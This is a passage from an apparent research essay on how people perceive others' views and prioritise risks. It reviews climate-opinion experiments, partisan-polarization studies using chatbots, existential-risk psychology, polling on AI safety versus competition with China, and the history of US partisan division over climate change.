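People who had seen the graphic still estimated public support for climate policies to be 2 to 3 points higher than people who hadn't seen it did. Among those who had started with the lowest estimates of support for a carbon tax, the difference was about 8 points. But the graphic had no detectable effect on people's own belief in human-caused warming, their support for climate policies, or their plans to fly less or change energy supplier. It made them think parliament was more likely to pass some of the policies, but this effect had disappeared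 by the second survey.

An effect was hard to find in Germany because Germans did not generally underestimate support. The median estimate of support for a carbon tax was 47 percent, while 41 percent of participants supported one. Individual estimates were still often wrong, typically by 14 to 20 points in either direction. But even people who had started with low estimates did not change their own views after seeing the graphic.

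Other researchers have also found little effect. Barnfield and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which information about public support for a carbon tax did little to make people accept it. They also describe an American experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, in which people became less willing to act on climate change themselves after being falsely told that only a small minority accepted that humans cause it and would consider acting on it. Telling people that a majority would act often had no effect.

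This is poor support for the idea that accurate figures change people's opinions, but the spiral of silence doesn't require that. It predicts that people who are already worried will talk more once they know others are worried too. Barnfield and colleagues did not measure how much their participants talked about climate change. Geiger and Swim found an effect on willingness to talk, but they studied students and gave some of them false information about their peers. None of these experiments tested whether accurate figures led people to discuss a risk more over the following months, or to rank it higher among their concerns.

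National figures may also matter less than what people think their friends believe. *Beliefs about whose beliefs* reports 602 interviews in China in 2018 about a policy of replacing coal heating with gas. People's beliefs about the views of their friends and family, and of Chinese people in general, strongly predicted their own support. But people assume that their friends agree with them, so some of this correlation probably arises because their own views shape what they think their friends believe.

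### Conversations that defy expectations

People might learn more about others' views from a conversation than from a chart. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each participant chose an issue that mattered to them, most often the economy, and discussed it briefly with an AI chatbot. The chatbot posed as a supporter of either the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

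The researchers compared each group with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Talking with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced the distance people perceived between the parties on the issue by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, from a starting level of about 50. It also reduced affective polarization by about 5 points. Talking with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the two measures by about 5 and 3 points, largely by making people feel colder toward their own party and further from its views. None of the conversations changed participants' own positions.

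At least four weeks later, nearly all of these effects had disappeared. But people who had met a dissenter from their own party still placed its members' views about 4 points further from their own than the comparison group did. So a single conversation may have a lasting effect on whether people see their own party as united.

The experiment can't show whether such conversations draw attention to a neglected risk. Kim and colleagues measured participants' feelings toward the parties, perceptions of party positions, own positions and reactions to the discussion, but not how high they ranked the issue or how urgently they wanted the government to act. The participants had also chosen issues they already cared about.

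The researchers also didn't test whether participants' impressions of the parties became more accurate. They assigned each chatbot its opinion, and the same method could persuade people that a rare view is common. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* provides better evidence on accuracy, because its chatbots gave a fairly realistic picture of the other party and made participants' guesses more accurate.

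Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were also most satisfied with a chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them, and most willing to have a similar conversation again. Outside an experiment, people may avoid the conversations that would correct their mistakes.

### Beliefs about other people's worry about AI

No survey appears to have asked people how worried they think others are about the risks of AI, though there is plenty of evidence about their own views. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. These surveys cover AI in general, so they don't show how many people fear a catastrophe.

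It is unclear from the climate research whether people would overestimate or underestimate how concerned others are about AI. The concerned majority will overestimate it if they assume that others think as they do. But if people judge by what they hear, and enthusiasts talk more than worriers, they will underestimate it. Pollsters could find out by asking people a question about AI and then having them guess the results for the whole country and for each party.

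## How messages about "us" and "them" change attention to a risk

Politicians who warn about a distant danger usually say whom it threatens. A speech about "our grandchildren" extends the group to people not yet born. A speech about building a technology before China does makes China the out-group, and one about humanity puts everyone in the same group. If people care most about dangers to their own group, such messages might change how they see a risk without giving them new information about it.

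Most effects in this research are small. Researchers often report them as Cohen's $d$, which is the average score of people who saw a message ($M_1$) minus the average of people who didn't ($M_0$), divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{SD}$$

If $d$ is 0.2, someone picked at random from the message group has about a 56 percent chance of scoring higher than someone picked from the other group. With no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

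### Whether future people count as "us"

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the idea of a moral circle, the boundary around everyone and everything a person thinks deserves moral concern. Early studies treated moral concern as all or nothing, according to *Moral expansiveness short form*, but psychologists now usually measure degrees of it.

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) found that among about 14,000 visitors to a research website, more conservative people identified more with their country (a correlation of 0.28) and less with all humanity (−0.34). These correlations account for only about 8 and 12 percent of the differences between people, so many conservatives feel close to humanity and many liberals are patriotic. Differences in love for family and friends were much smaller, with correlations under 0.07.

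In another study, about 130 people divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 circles, ranging from immediate family to everything in existence, including rocks. Conservatives gave a larger share to humans (0.32). But because the number of units was fixed, giving any to animals left fewer for people. When the researchers let about 260 other people give out as many units as they liked, liberals and conservatives did not differ detectably in how many they gave overall or to humans. Conservatives still gave humans a somewhat larger share (0.14).

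None of the 16 circles contained future people, who are hard to place because a great-great-grandchild, for example, is both a relative and a stranger. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024) suggests that distant generations are in a sense "the ultimate outgroup", since nobody alive today will meet them. In *Responsibility to future generations*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) emphasize the family connection instead. They argue that people of all political views put relatives first, so a duty to future generations should divide the parties less than a duty to the climate does.

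In European surveys from 2009 to 2011, interviewers asked 109,513 people in 34 countries whether society should reform for the benefit of future generations, even at some sacrifice now. At least half agreed in every country except Latvia, where 48 percent did, and the correlation between agreeing and being on the left or right was only 0.03. The surveys took place soon after a financial crisis, though, and someone thinking about government debt could have agreed as readily as someone thinking about the climate.

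Syropoulos and colleagues surveyed 1,800 people in the United States, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and found that Democrats felt the most responsible for future generations. But Republicans felt more responsible for them than for reducing climate change, by 0.60 to 0.83 standard deviations depending on the wording. For Democrats the difference was between 0.07 and 0.40. So the parties seem to differ less over future generations than over climate change.

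People can accept a duty to future generations and still leave them out when they judge how bad a catastrophe would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population as second, and one that kills everybody as the worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everybody dying.

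Going from no deaths to 80 percent of people dying adds far more deaths than going from 80 to 100 percent. But humanity can recover if 20 percent survive, and perhaps continue for a very long time, which it can't do if everyone dies. Someone who gives a lot of weight to people who might live later should therefore say that the difference between 80 and 100 percent is greater. Few people said so until the researchers changed the question.

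| Version of the question | Britain (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23 | 19 |
| The victims are zebras | 44 | 35 |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a wonderful future | 77 | 67 |

*Share who judged the difference between 80 and 100 percent to be greater.*

The zebra and sterility versions suggest that sympathy for the immediate victims makes people think less about the future, though the sterility result was not statistically significant in the United States. The reminder about long-term consequences doubled the share in both countries, so many people had apparently overlooked future generations rather than decided that they don't count. But the reminder nearly gave participants the answer, because it stated that humanity would have no future if everyone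 died.

Schubert and colleagues also asked the standard question of people who consider reducing such risks the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the usual ranking, 86 percent said the last 20 percent was the greater difference. This suggests that the judgment is connected to what people work on, though the group was small and had probably read Parfit's argument or something like it. For everyone else, the experiment measured a moral judgment about imaginary outcomes, not whether they think about extinction without being asked or how high they rank it.

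### Appeals to duty and legacy

Syropoulos and colleagues also ran an experiment on 3,175 Americans to test which messages make people feel responsible for future generations, and whether that feeling affects their views on climate policy. Some participants wrote a letter to a person born that year, who would be 28 in 2050, about what they could do now to create a sustainable future. Others wrote about the legacy they hoped to leave, or about sacrifices earlier generations had made for them. One group watched a one-minute video about preserving the Grand Canyon. Another read a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a central moral duty. A comparison group described their daily routine.

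| Message | Responsibility to future generations ($d$) | Support for climate policy ($d$) | Donation to a tree-planting charity ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to 2050 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Past sacrifices | 0.22 | 0.02* | 0.05* |
| Legacy | 0.21 | 0.11* | 0.09* |
| Grand Canyon video | 0.15 | 0.10* | 0.08* |
| Longtermism passage | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05* |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

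Every message made people feel more responsible for future generations, but only the letter and the longtermism passage clearly raised support for climate policy. The essay about past sacrifices, which didn't mention the environment, had the second-largest effect on responsibility and almost none on policy support, so feeling more responsible for future generations doesn't automatically lead people to support a particular measure on their behalf. The longtermism passage, by contrast, had the smallest effect on responsibility and the second-largest on policy support.

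The letter-writing task did best on every measure, but it also included listing what one could do for a sustainable future, so it may have worked partly by reminding people of the environment. Only 478 people were left in that group, compared with 552 in the comparison group. Some may have given up on the writing, in which case those who finished may have been keener than average. Participants said how much of a possible $10 prize they would donate, and the letter raised the average by 49 cents, from $3.31 to $3.80.

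These results are mainly about Democrats, who outnumbered Republicans in the sample by 1,654 to 469. The study lasted about seven minutes, so it can't show whether any of the effects persisted until the next day.

Future people can't praise or shun anyone alive today, so a sense of duty to them has to motivate people without the social rewards that keep them loyal to a party. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* (2026) found that wanting to have a real impact led people to make more environmentally friendly choices for later generations. It argues that wanting a good reputation helps less, because later generations won't judge them for decades. People who hold longtermist beliefs also tend to care more about present-day out-groups, according to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*. Appeals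 to distant generations may therefore be received best by people whose moral circle is already wide.

### A rival country

People who worry about a technology's dangers don't always support slowing its development, particularly if a rival might not slow down too. Goddard reports that in the September 2026 Politico poll, most respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the danger. Many, especially Trump's voters, also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and other countries.

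Some people may want their group to have the lead for its own sake, like the participants in Tajfel's experiments, and accept a greater danger to everyone to keep that lead.

But a person can oppose a slowdown without caring who wins. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of disaster is 10 percent if the United States and China both race, 9 percent if only the United States slows down, and 2 percent if both do. By slowing down alone, the United States would give up its lead and lower the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Someone who believes these figures could take the danger very seriously, oppose slowing down alone, and support a treaty to slow both countries.

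Other polls have found more support for caution, depending on the choice they offered. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether people prioritized safety or innovation, without mentioning another country. Safety was the priority for 76 percent and innovation for 12 percent. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China. The Fox question mentioned China but, at least as Balara describes it, didn't say that being careful could mean losing.

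The polling firm Change Research did tell voters that China might take the lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 still preferred stricter rules. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them. The Politico result may have been closer because people find "slowing down" harder to accept than "stricter rules", and the five months between the two polls may also have mattered.

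Support for caution seems to shrink as the question makes the possible loss to China more explicit. But the pollsters interviewed different people at different times, and their questions differed in several words. None of them mentioned China to only a random half of respondents, so the effect of the rivalry itself is uncertain.

Invoking a rival country may also divide the parties. In *Trump and AI*, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, a gap of 7 points. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, a gap of 20 points. This fits Waytz's finding that conservatives identify more with their country, but it also fits cue-taking, because Trump has argued that a slowdown would benefit China.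 A poll can't separate the two explanations, since Republican voters are both more attached to the nation and led by the person making that argument.

Age made a bigger difference than party in Pew's survey. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 or older considered American leadership highly important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was already ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. A question about "falling behind" may therefore describe something many respondents think has already happened.

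These polls all measured policy preferences or how important people thought it was to lead, not attention to the danger. A contest with China could make people think about AI more often while making them less willing to slow it down.

### Humanity against machines

In theory, a shared problem can turn two groups into one. At the end of his 1954 summer camp experiment, Sherif gave two teams of boys problems they could solve only together, such as a failed water supply, and the teams became friendlier toward each other. Some writers hope that advanced AI could unite humanity in a similar way.

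Across six studies in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Jackson, Castelo and Gray found that people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human out-groups, and that reminding people of robot workers reduced prejudice. Participants became more accepting of people of other races and religions as leaders or relatives by marriage, and divided wages more equally in a simulated economy. They attribute this to panhumanism, a sense that all human beings belong to one group, since differences such as religion seem smaller when people are compared with robots.

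Gamez-Djokic and Waytz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, published the same year. In American and European surveys going back to the 1980s, people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigrants. They also found in an experiment that automation could increase discrimination against immigrants when a company was laying off workers. The results may be compatible if the effect depends on what people associate with robots. People could feel closer to one another when they see robots as alien, but still compete for the remaining jobs when robots replace workers.

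Both teams studied how thinking about machines changes people's attitudes to one another. Neither measured whether a sense of common humanity makes people pay more attention to the dangers of AI, which a campaigner who talks about "humanity" would want to know.

The closest evidence is indirect. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents gave more weight to a goal in which "us" meant humans than to one in which it meant Americans. But unlike respondents to the Politico and Change Research polls, they did not have to choose between the two goals.

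A common enemy may not unite people for long. COVID-19 was a nonhuman threat to everyone, but Americans divided over it within weeks. AI is even harder to treat as an outsider, because companies and governments build it, and people can blame whichever of them they already dislike. Appeals to shared humanity may also be less persuasive to conservatives, who on average identify less with humanity as a whole.

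### Messages fitted to a group's values

A campaigner can also change the argument without changing who counts as "us" or finding a messenger from the audience's own side.

The approach relies on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on a few basic concerns. *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations* lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, which protect individuals, and less to the other three, which hold groups together. An argument about suffering polar bears may therefore appeal mainly to liberals.

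In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that environmental messages in newspapers and public service announcements appealed mostly to care. They then wrote a message that appealed to purity by presenting pollution as contamination, and reported that it largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* extends this technique, known as moral reframing, from policies to politicians.

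In *Past-Focused Environmental Comparisons Promote Proenvironmental Outcomes for Conservatives* (2016), Matthew Baldwin and Joris Lammers argued that conservatives look to the past more than liberals do, so warnings about the future suit them badly. Across six studies, comparing the present environment with a healthier past instead of a worse future largely closed the gap between liberals and conservatives. But Kim, Hammond and Milfont did not find this effect when they repeated the work with a preregistered plan in *Do Past-Focused Environmental Messages Promote Pro-Environmentalism to Conservatives?* (2021).

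Moral reframing changes only a few sentences of a message, so it is unlikely to undo a political division that took decades to form. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, asked 958 people about moral values while varying which political group the acts affected. Conservatives valued loyalty, authority and purity more than liberals did even when the group was politically moderate, as the theory behind moral reframing predicts. But liberals and conservatives both endorsed moral values more strongly when the acts affected their own side. This suggests that the theory leaves out an important factor, because who benefits may matter as well as the value an argument appeals to. For example, an appeal to purity might still fail with conservatives who think that mostly liberals would benefit.

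*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* provides the best evidence on how much messages can achieve. It reports a test of 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Experts had proposed the messages, including one that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) describes a later test of the same kind and explains the advantage of this design. Separate studies may find different effects because their samples, years or outcome measures differ, but comparing messages in one study holds these constant.

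The effects were small, and different messages did best on different measures. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3 percent. A letter to a member of a future generation, like the one Syropoulos and colleagues used, raised policy support the most, by 2.6 percent. Messages that provoked negative emotions made people 12.1 percent more willing to share climate information, but sharing a post takes little effort. None of the 11 messages increased how much work people did on a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

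The effects were also largely limited to people who weren't skeptical about climate change. This is discouraging for moral reframing, which is meant to reach skeptics. Like nearly all experiments on reframing, the contest measured beliefs, support and behavior, but not how high people ranked climate change among other problems.

### When a more persuasive case leaves priorities unchanged

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63 percent agreed. But when they had 251 others rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes.

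Preventing extinction ranked low even though people considered extinction possible. The median American estimate of its chance within a century was 5 percent, but the median participant thought the chance would have to be 30 percent before preventing it should come first. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

The researchers then tried to change people's priorities with arguments about the stakes rather than group membership. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first said how likely a risk to a city of one million people would have to be to become the highest priority. When they compared that risk with the death of everyone on Earth, the median chance they required for extinction to become the highest priority fell from 20 to 9.5 percent.

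Yet the participants' priorities hardly changed. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer to spend on current problems) to 3 (strongly prefer to spend on preventing extinction), the average was 0.64 for people who had considered the city and 0.54 for the rest. With a standard deviation of about 1.5, the difference is small ($d = 0.07$) and could easily be due to chance.

Another experiment gave some of its 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. The training also had no effect on priorities, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people may put relieving present suffering ahead of protecting the future. Either would help explain why someone can accept an entire argument about future generations and still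 want the money to go to hospitals.

But the answers did differ between experiments. People who had received no special message averaged 0.54 in the experiment about the city and −0.68 in the one about probability, although the two used nearly the same question. That difference is about twelve times the effect of thinking about the city. The samples may have differed, or participants in the city experiment may have been influenced by having just read about a disaster that would certainly kill everyone if it happened.

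## How climate change became a partisan priority

Climate change did not start out as a Democratic cause. During the 1988 presidential campaign, the Republican candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1991, 78 percent of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup they considered themselves environmentalists. In March 2026, only 6 percent of Republicans said they worried "a great deal" about climate change, a record low, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*.

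Americans have become less likely to call themselves environmentalists. By 2016 only 42 percent did, and the share was 56 percent among Democrats and 27 percent among Republicans. It had fallen in both parties, so partisanship can't be the only reason, but it fell more than twice as much among Republicans as among Democrats.

Republicans still worry about some environmental problems. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 38 percent worried a great deal about polluted drinking water (Miami Herald, 2026). A Republican who rejects the label "environmentalist" may be rejecting a view about the climate, or the sort of person the word brings to mind, and still want clean rivers. But the division over climate change may be spreading to other environmental questions. Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, in *Long-Run Trends in Partisan Polarization of Climate Policy-Relevant Attitudes Across Countries*, cite research by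 Egan, Konisky and Mullin, who found that Americans increasingly think of the environment mainly in terms of climate change and divide over the environment accordingly.

### When the parties' voters parted

In 1997, just before Bill Clinton and Al Gore hosted a White House conference on climate change, Democratic and Republican voters still largely agreed about the issue. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024) tracks opinion since that year on whether the world has been warming and whether humans are at least partly responsible if it has. On these two questions, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 8 points in 1997 to 30 in 2011. On a broader set of seven questions, which also covered trust in climate scientists and several regulations, the average gap was 9 points in 1997 and grew fastest between 2007 and 2013, from 15 points to 31.

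Resources for the Future also reports a record gap of 35 points on the two questions in 2024, but this may be a mistake. It gives two figures for the share of Republicans who believed in 2024 that the world had been warming, 54 percent and 43 percent. The record depends on the lower figure, which is also the share of Republicans who trusted climate scientists. With the higher figure, the average gap would be about 29 points, slightly below its 2011 level. In a 2025 survey by the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion, 52 percent of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming, which fits the higher figure better. The seven-question gap, 38 points in 2024, would be a record with either figure.

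Gallup asks people whether human activity or natural changes are the main cause of warming, a question that has always divided the parties. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans chose human activity. By 2026, the Democratic share had risen to 90 percent, while the Republican share had fallen to 28 percent, the larger change of the two.

Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change. Since 2017, the averages have been 69 and 11 percent. The gap grew by 24 points, 20 of them from increased worry among Democrats. The share of independents who worried a great deal also rose, from 29 to 45 percent, so the increase probably wasn't just Democrats following their leaders.

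In the American studies that Caldwell and colleagues review, Republicans became more skeptical about climate change from the 1990s, and Democrats became more concerned only later. Whatever first divided the parties may therefore not explain why they kept moving apart after 2016.

### Working through the priority gap

Pew Research Center's annual question about "top priorities" comes closer to measuring attention than questions about worry do. *After Seismic Political Shift, Modest Changes in Public's Policy Agenda* (2017) reported that in January 2017, 62 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans called dealing with climate change a top priority for the president and Congress. This partisan gap was already the widest among the 21 issues surveyed, partly because the Democratic figure had risen from 46 percent in two years. In Pew's January 2020 survey, the figures were 78 and 21 percent.

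The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called climate change a top priority grew from 47 to 57 points, but both shares rose. With the two parties weighted equally, the combined share rose from 38.5 to 49.5 percent. Democrats contributed 8 of those 11 points and Republicans 3.

Partisan sorting alone can't explain the rise in the share of people who called climate change a top priority, because that share stays the same when voters only switch parties. But attention also became more closely tied to party as it rose, mostly through changes among people who did not make climate a priority. Assuming parties of equal size, Democrats made up about 80 percent of those who called it a top priority in both years. Among those who did not, the Republican share rose from 69 to 78 percent, and by 2020 relatively few Democrats remained in that group.

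The Republican increase is less certain than the Democratic one. Pew found no statistically significant change among Republicans between 2016 and 2020, and the 2017 survey had only 1,502 respondents in total, so some of the 6-point rise may be due to chance. If there was no real change among Republicans, Democrats account for nearly all of the growth in attention.

| Question | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
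|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top priority (telephone) | January 2017 | 62 | 15 | 47 |
| Top priority (telephone) | January 2020 | 78 | 21 | 57 |
| Top priority (online) | January 2021 | 59 | 14 | 45 |
| Top priority (online) | January 2024 | 59 | 12 | 47 |
| Very big problem (online) | Early 2025 | 67 | 13 | 54 |
| Very big problem (online) | April 2026 | 63 | 14 | 49 |

*Pew figures. Both parties include independents who lean toward them.*

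The share of Democrats calling climate change a top priority fell 19 points between 2020 and 2021, but these figures can't show how much their priorities changed. Pew Research Center's *Economy and COVID-19 Top the Public's Policy Agenda for 2021* (2021) warns against comparing the two years. Pew had moved the survey from the telephone to the internet, and people may be more likely to call an issue a top priority when talking to an interviewer. The pandemic also began between the two surveys.

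Democrats who responded online gave the same answer in 2021 and 2024, but climate change was a low priority for the country as a whole. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Top Policy Priority for 2024* (2024), 36 percent called it a top priority, ranking it 18th of 20 issues. Twelve percent said the president and Congress should not deal with it at all, a larger share than for any other issue.

The gap in attention between the parties is even clearer in how strongly their members hold their views. In a 2024 Resources for the Future survey, 37 percent of Democrats, 18 percent of independents and 5 percent of Republicans said global warming was extremely important to them personally. Only 36 percent of Republicans were extremely or very sure of their view on whether the world had been warming, compared with 84 percent of Democrats. Many Republicans apparently have no firm opinion on the subject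 and seldom think about it.

### A decline among Democrats

Pew has also long asked people whether climate change is a "very big problem" for the country. Pew Research Center's *Americans Continue to View Several Economic Issues as Top National Problems* (2025) reported that 67 percent of Democrats said it was. A year later, Gracia and Shepard's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) reported 63 percent. With samples of this size, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 3 points, so the small decline is probably real.

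Climate change fell from fourth to seventh among the problems Democrats considered biggest, as they became more worried about nearly every economic issue. The share of Democrats who called inflation a very big problem rose from 53 to 74 percent, and the share who said the same of the federal budget deficit rose from 47 to 66 percent. This fits the evidence that issues compete for attention, though supporters of the party out of power also tend to judge the economy harshly.

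Democrats' views on the climate itself have not obviously changed. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that 75 percent of Democrats attributed warming mostly to human activity, about the same as in 2023, and 87 percent said the federal government was doing too little. But 69 percent expected the world to do too little to avoid the worst effects, up from 51 percent in 2022. Some Democrats may have reached the discouraged stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle.

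Answers to one Gallup question do suggest a change in belief among Democrats. The share who said the effects of warming had already begun fell from 91 percent in 2025 to 82 percent in 2026, according to Green Queen's *In Trump's America, Only 14% of Republicans Call Climate Change A Threat*. Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people, of whom perhaps 300 are Democrats, so it would take another year or two of data to show whether the drop was more than a fluctuation.

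One Democratic think tank, the Searchlight Institute, has advised the party's politicians to drop the subject of climate change, since it isn't a priority for voters, according to Fortune's *The Earth is sizzling, but 'climate hushing' is hot right now* (2026). The 2035 Initiative at the University of California, Santa Barbara, replied that emphasizing climate change helps politicians modestly, and advised Democrats to lead with the cost of living but keep climate on the agenda. Deiseroth (2026), in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, published by Searchlight, objects that generic climate messages always do well in tests but that this doesn't translate into votes.

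If Democratic politicians do go quiet, Brulle's results imply that public concern should fall, while Merkley and Stecula's imply that Republican skepticism should soften, because Republicans would have fewer Democratic messages to react against. If both happened, the priority gap could shrink even as the risk received less attention overall.

### Whether distance explains the gap

In April 2026 the gap between the parties was 49 points on climate change, 43 points on illegal immigration and 41 points on gun violence. If people rely on party more when a danger is remote, the gap on climate change should be far larger than the gaps on problems people can see, such as gun violence, but it is not much larger. Whatever divides Americans over guns and immigration might be enough to explain most of the division over climate change.

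The partisan gap over climate change has not yet narrowed, even though the harm is becoming visible. Kennedy and Pula found that 85 percent of Democrats but only 49 percent of Republicans thought extreme weather had become more frequent in the United States. Democrats were far more likely to say so in every region, so differences in local weather can't fully explain the gap.

Weather seems to affect the national level of worry about climate change. In each of the three years when most Americans told Gallup that the winter was unusually warm (2012, 2016 and 2017), the share who worried a great deal about it was at least 5 percentage points higher than the year before. Two of those were presidential election years and the third began with Trump's inauguration, so weather may not be the only cause.

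### Differences among Republicans

Republicans differ among themselves about climate change much more than Democrats do, especially by age. These are Kennedy and Pula's figures for March 2026:

| View | Republicans under 30 (%) | Republicans 50 and over (%) | All Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is harming people in the US a great deal or quite a bit | 31 | 15 | 68 |
| The federal government is doing too little about it | 48 | 21 | 87 |
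| The US should take part in international efforts | 68 | 45 | 92 |

Among Republicans under 30, 39 percent said warming was mostly due to human activity, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 or older. Even the youngest Republicans were far less likely to say this than Democrats of any age.

Pew found that 20 percent of Republicans attributed warming mostly to humans in 2016 and 21 percent did in 2026, despite ten years of generational replacement. This gives little support to the idea that the partisan gap will close as older Republicans die. Some young Republicans may adopt their party's usual view as they get older, and others may leave the party. Pew would have to follow the same people for years to tell which is happening.

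Republicans' views on climate change also vary by ideology and gender. In 2026, 31 percent of moderate and liberal Republicans attributed warming mostly to humans, compared with 14 percent of conservative Republicans. The gap on government action was wider in Pew's 2020 figures, when 65 percent of moderate and liberal Republicans thought Washington was doing too little, compared with 24 percent of conservative Republicans. Republican women were also more likely than Republican men to think so, by 46 to 34 percent.

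Attachment to Donald Trump may now divide Republicans on climate change as much as ideology does. Navigator Research's *A majority of Americans see climate change as a serious problem today* reports a 2025 poll in which 46 percent of all Republicans called climate change a serious problem, compared with 63 percent of Republicans outside Trump's "MAGA" movement. Republicans who identify as MAGA may also differ from other Republicans in age and ideology, so this doesn't show that loyalty to Trump caused the difference.

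Education makes almost no difference to whether Republicans think humans are responsible for climate change. About one in five says so at every level of education. Among Democrats, the share rises from 63 percent of people with no more than a high school diploma to 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Better-educated Republicans are more likely than less-educated ones to cite natural patterns (48 percent against 29 percent) and less likely to say they are unsure. This resembles Kahan's finding that the two sides are furthest apart among people who know the most science. The pattern is equally compatible with an explanation based on trust, in which educated people in each party know better what the experts they trust have said.

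### Competing explanations

Companies in oil, coal, car manufacturing and other industries formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent much of the 1990s disputing climate science and lobbying against limits on emissions. Around 2002, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised the party's politicians to emphasize scientific uncertainty. Caldwell and colleagues note that several American researchers attribute the partisan division over climate change partly to campaigns like these.

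By 1997, the industry had been trying to spread doubt about climate change for eight years, yet Democrats and Republicans were still only 8 points apart. Such campaigns may take a long time to work. But judging from the dates, I think it more likely that doubt from industry had little to do with party until politicians and commentators on one side took it up.

Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans were reacting against Al Gore and other Democrats who had become the public face of climate change. This explanation fits the dates better, because the partisan gap grew fastest in the years after Gore's film. It doesn't easily explain why Democrats account for most of the growth in worry since 2017. Australia and New Zealand also became sharply divided, even though Gore wasn't a politician there, but another left-of-center leader could have had the same effect in those countries.

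Republican officials moved to the right on climate change after 2008. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate that year, proposed a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared in a 2008 advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, to call for action on climate change. By 2011, Gingrich was running for president and had disowned the advertisement. This shift came in the middle of the period when Republican and Democratic voters diverged fastest on the issue.

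The shift among Republican leaders is hard to separate from the prominence of Democrats on climate change, since both happened within a few years. It is also unclear whether Republican leaders or voters moved first. Gingrich may have been responding to voters who had already turned against climate action. Experiments on party cues show that leaders can change their supporters' views, but they can't show how much of the historical change leaders caused.

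In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Climate Change and Policies to Address the Issue* (2024), 56 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats said that climate policies generally hurt the economy. Three-quarters of Republicans were suspicious of the groups pushing for action. Like the experiments on solution aversion, these answers suggest that some people resist seeing climate change as a problem because they dislike the remedies.

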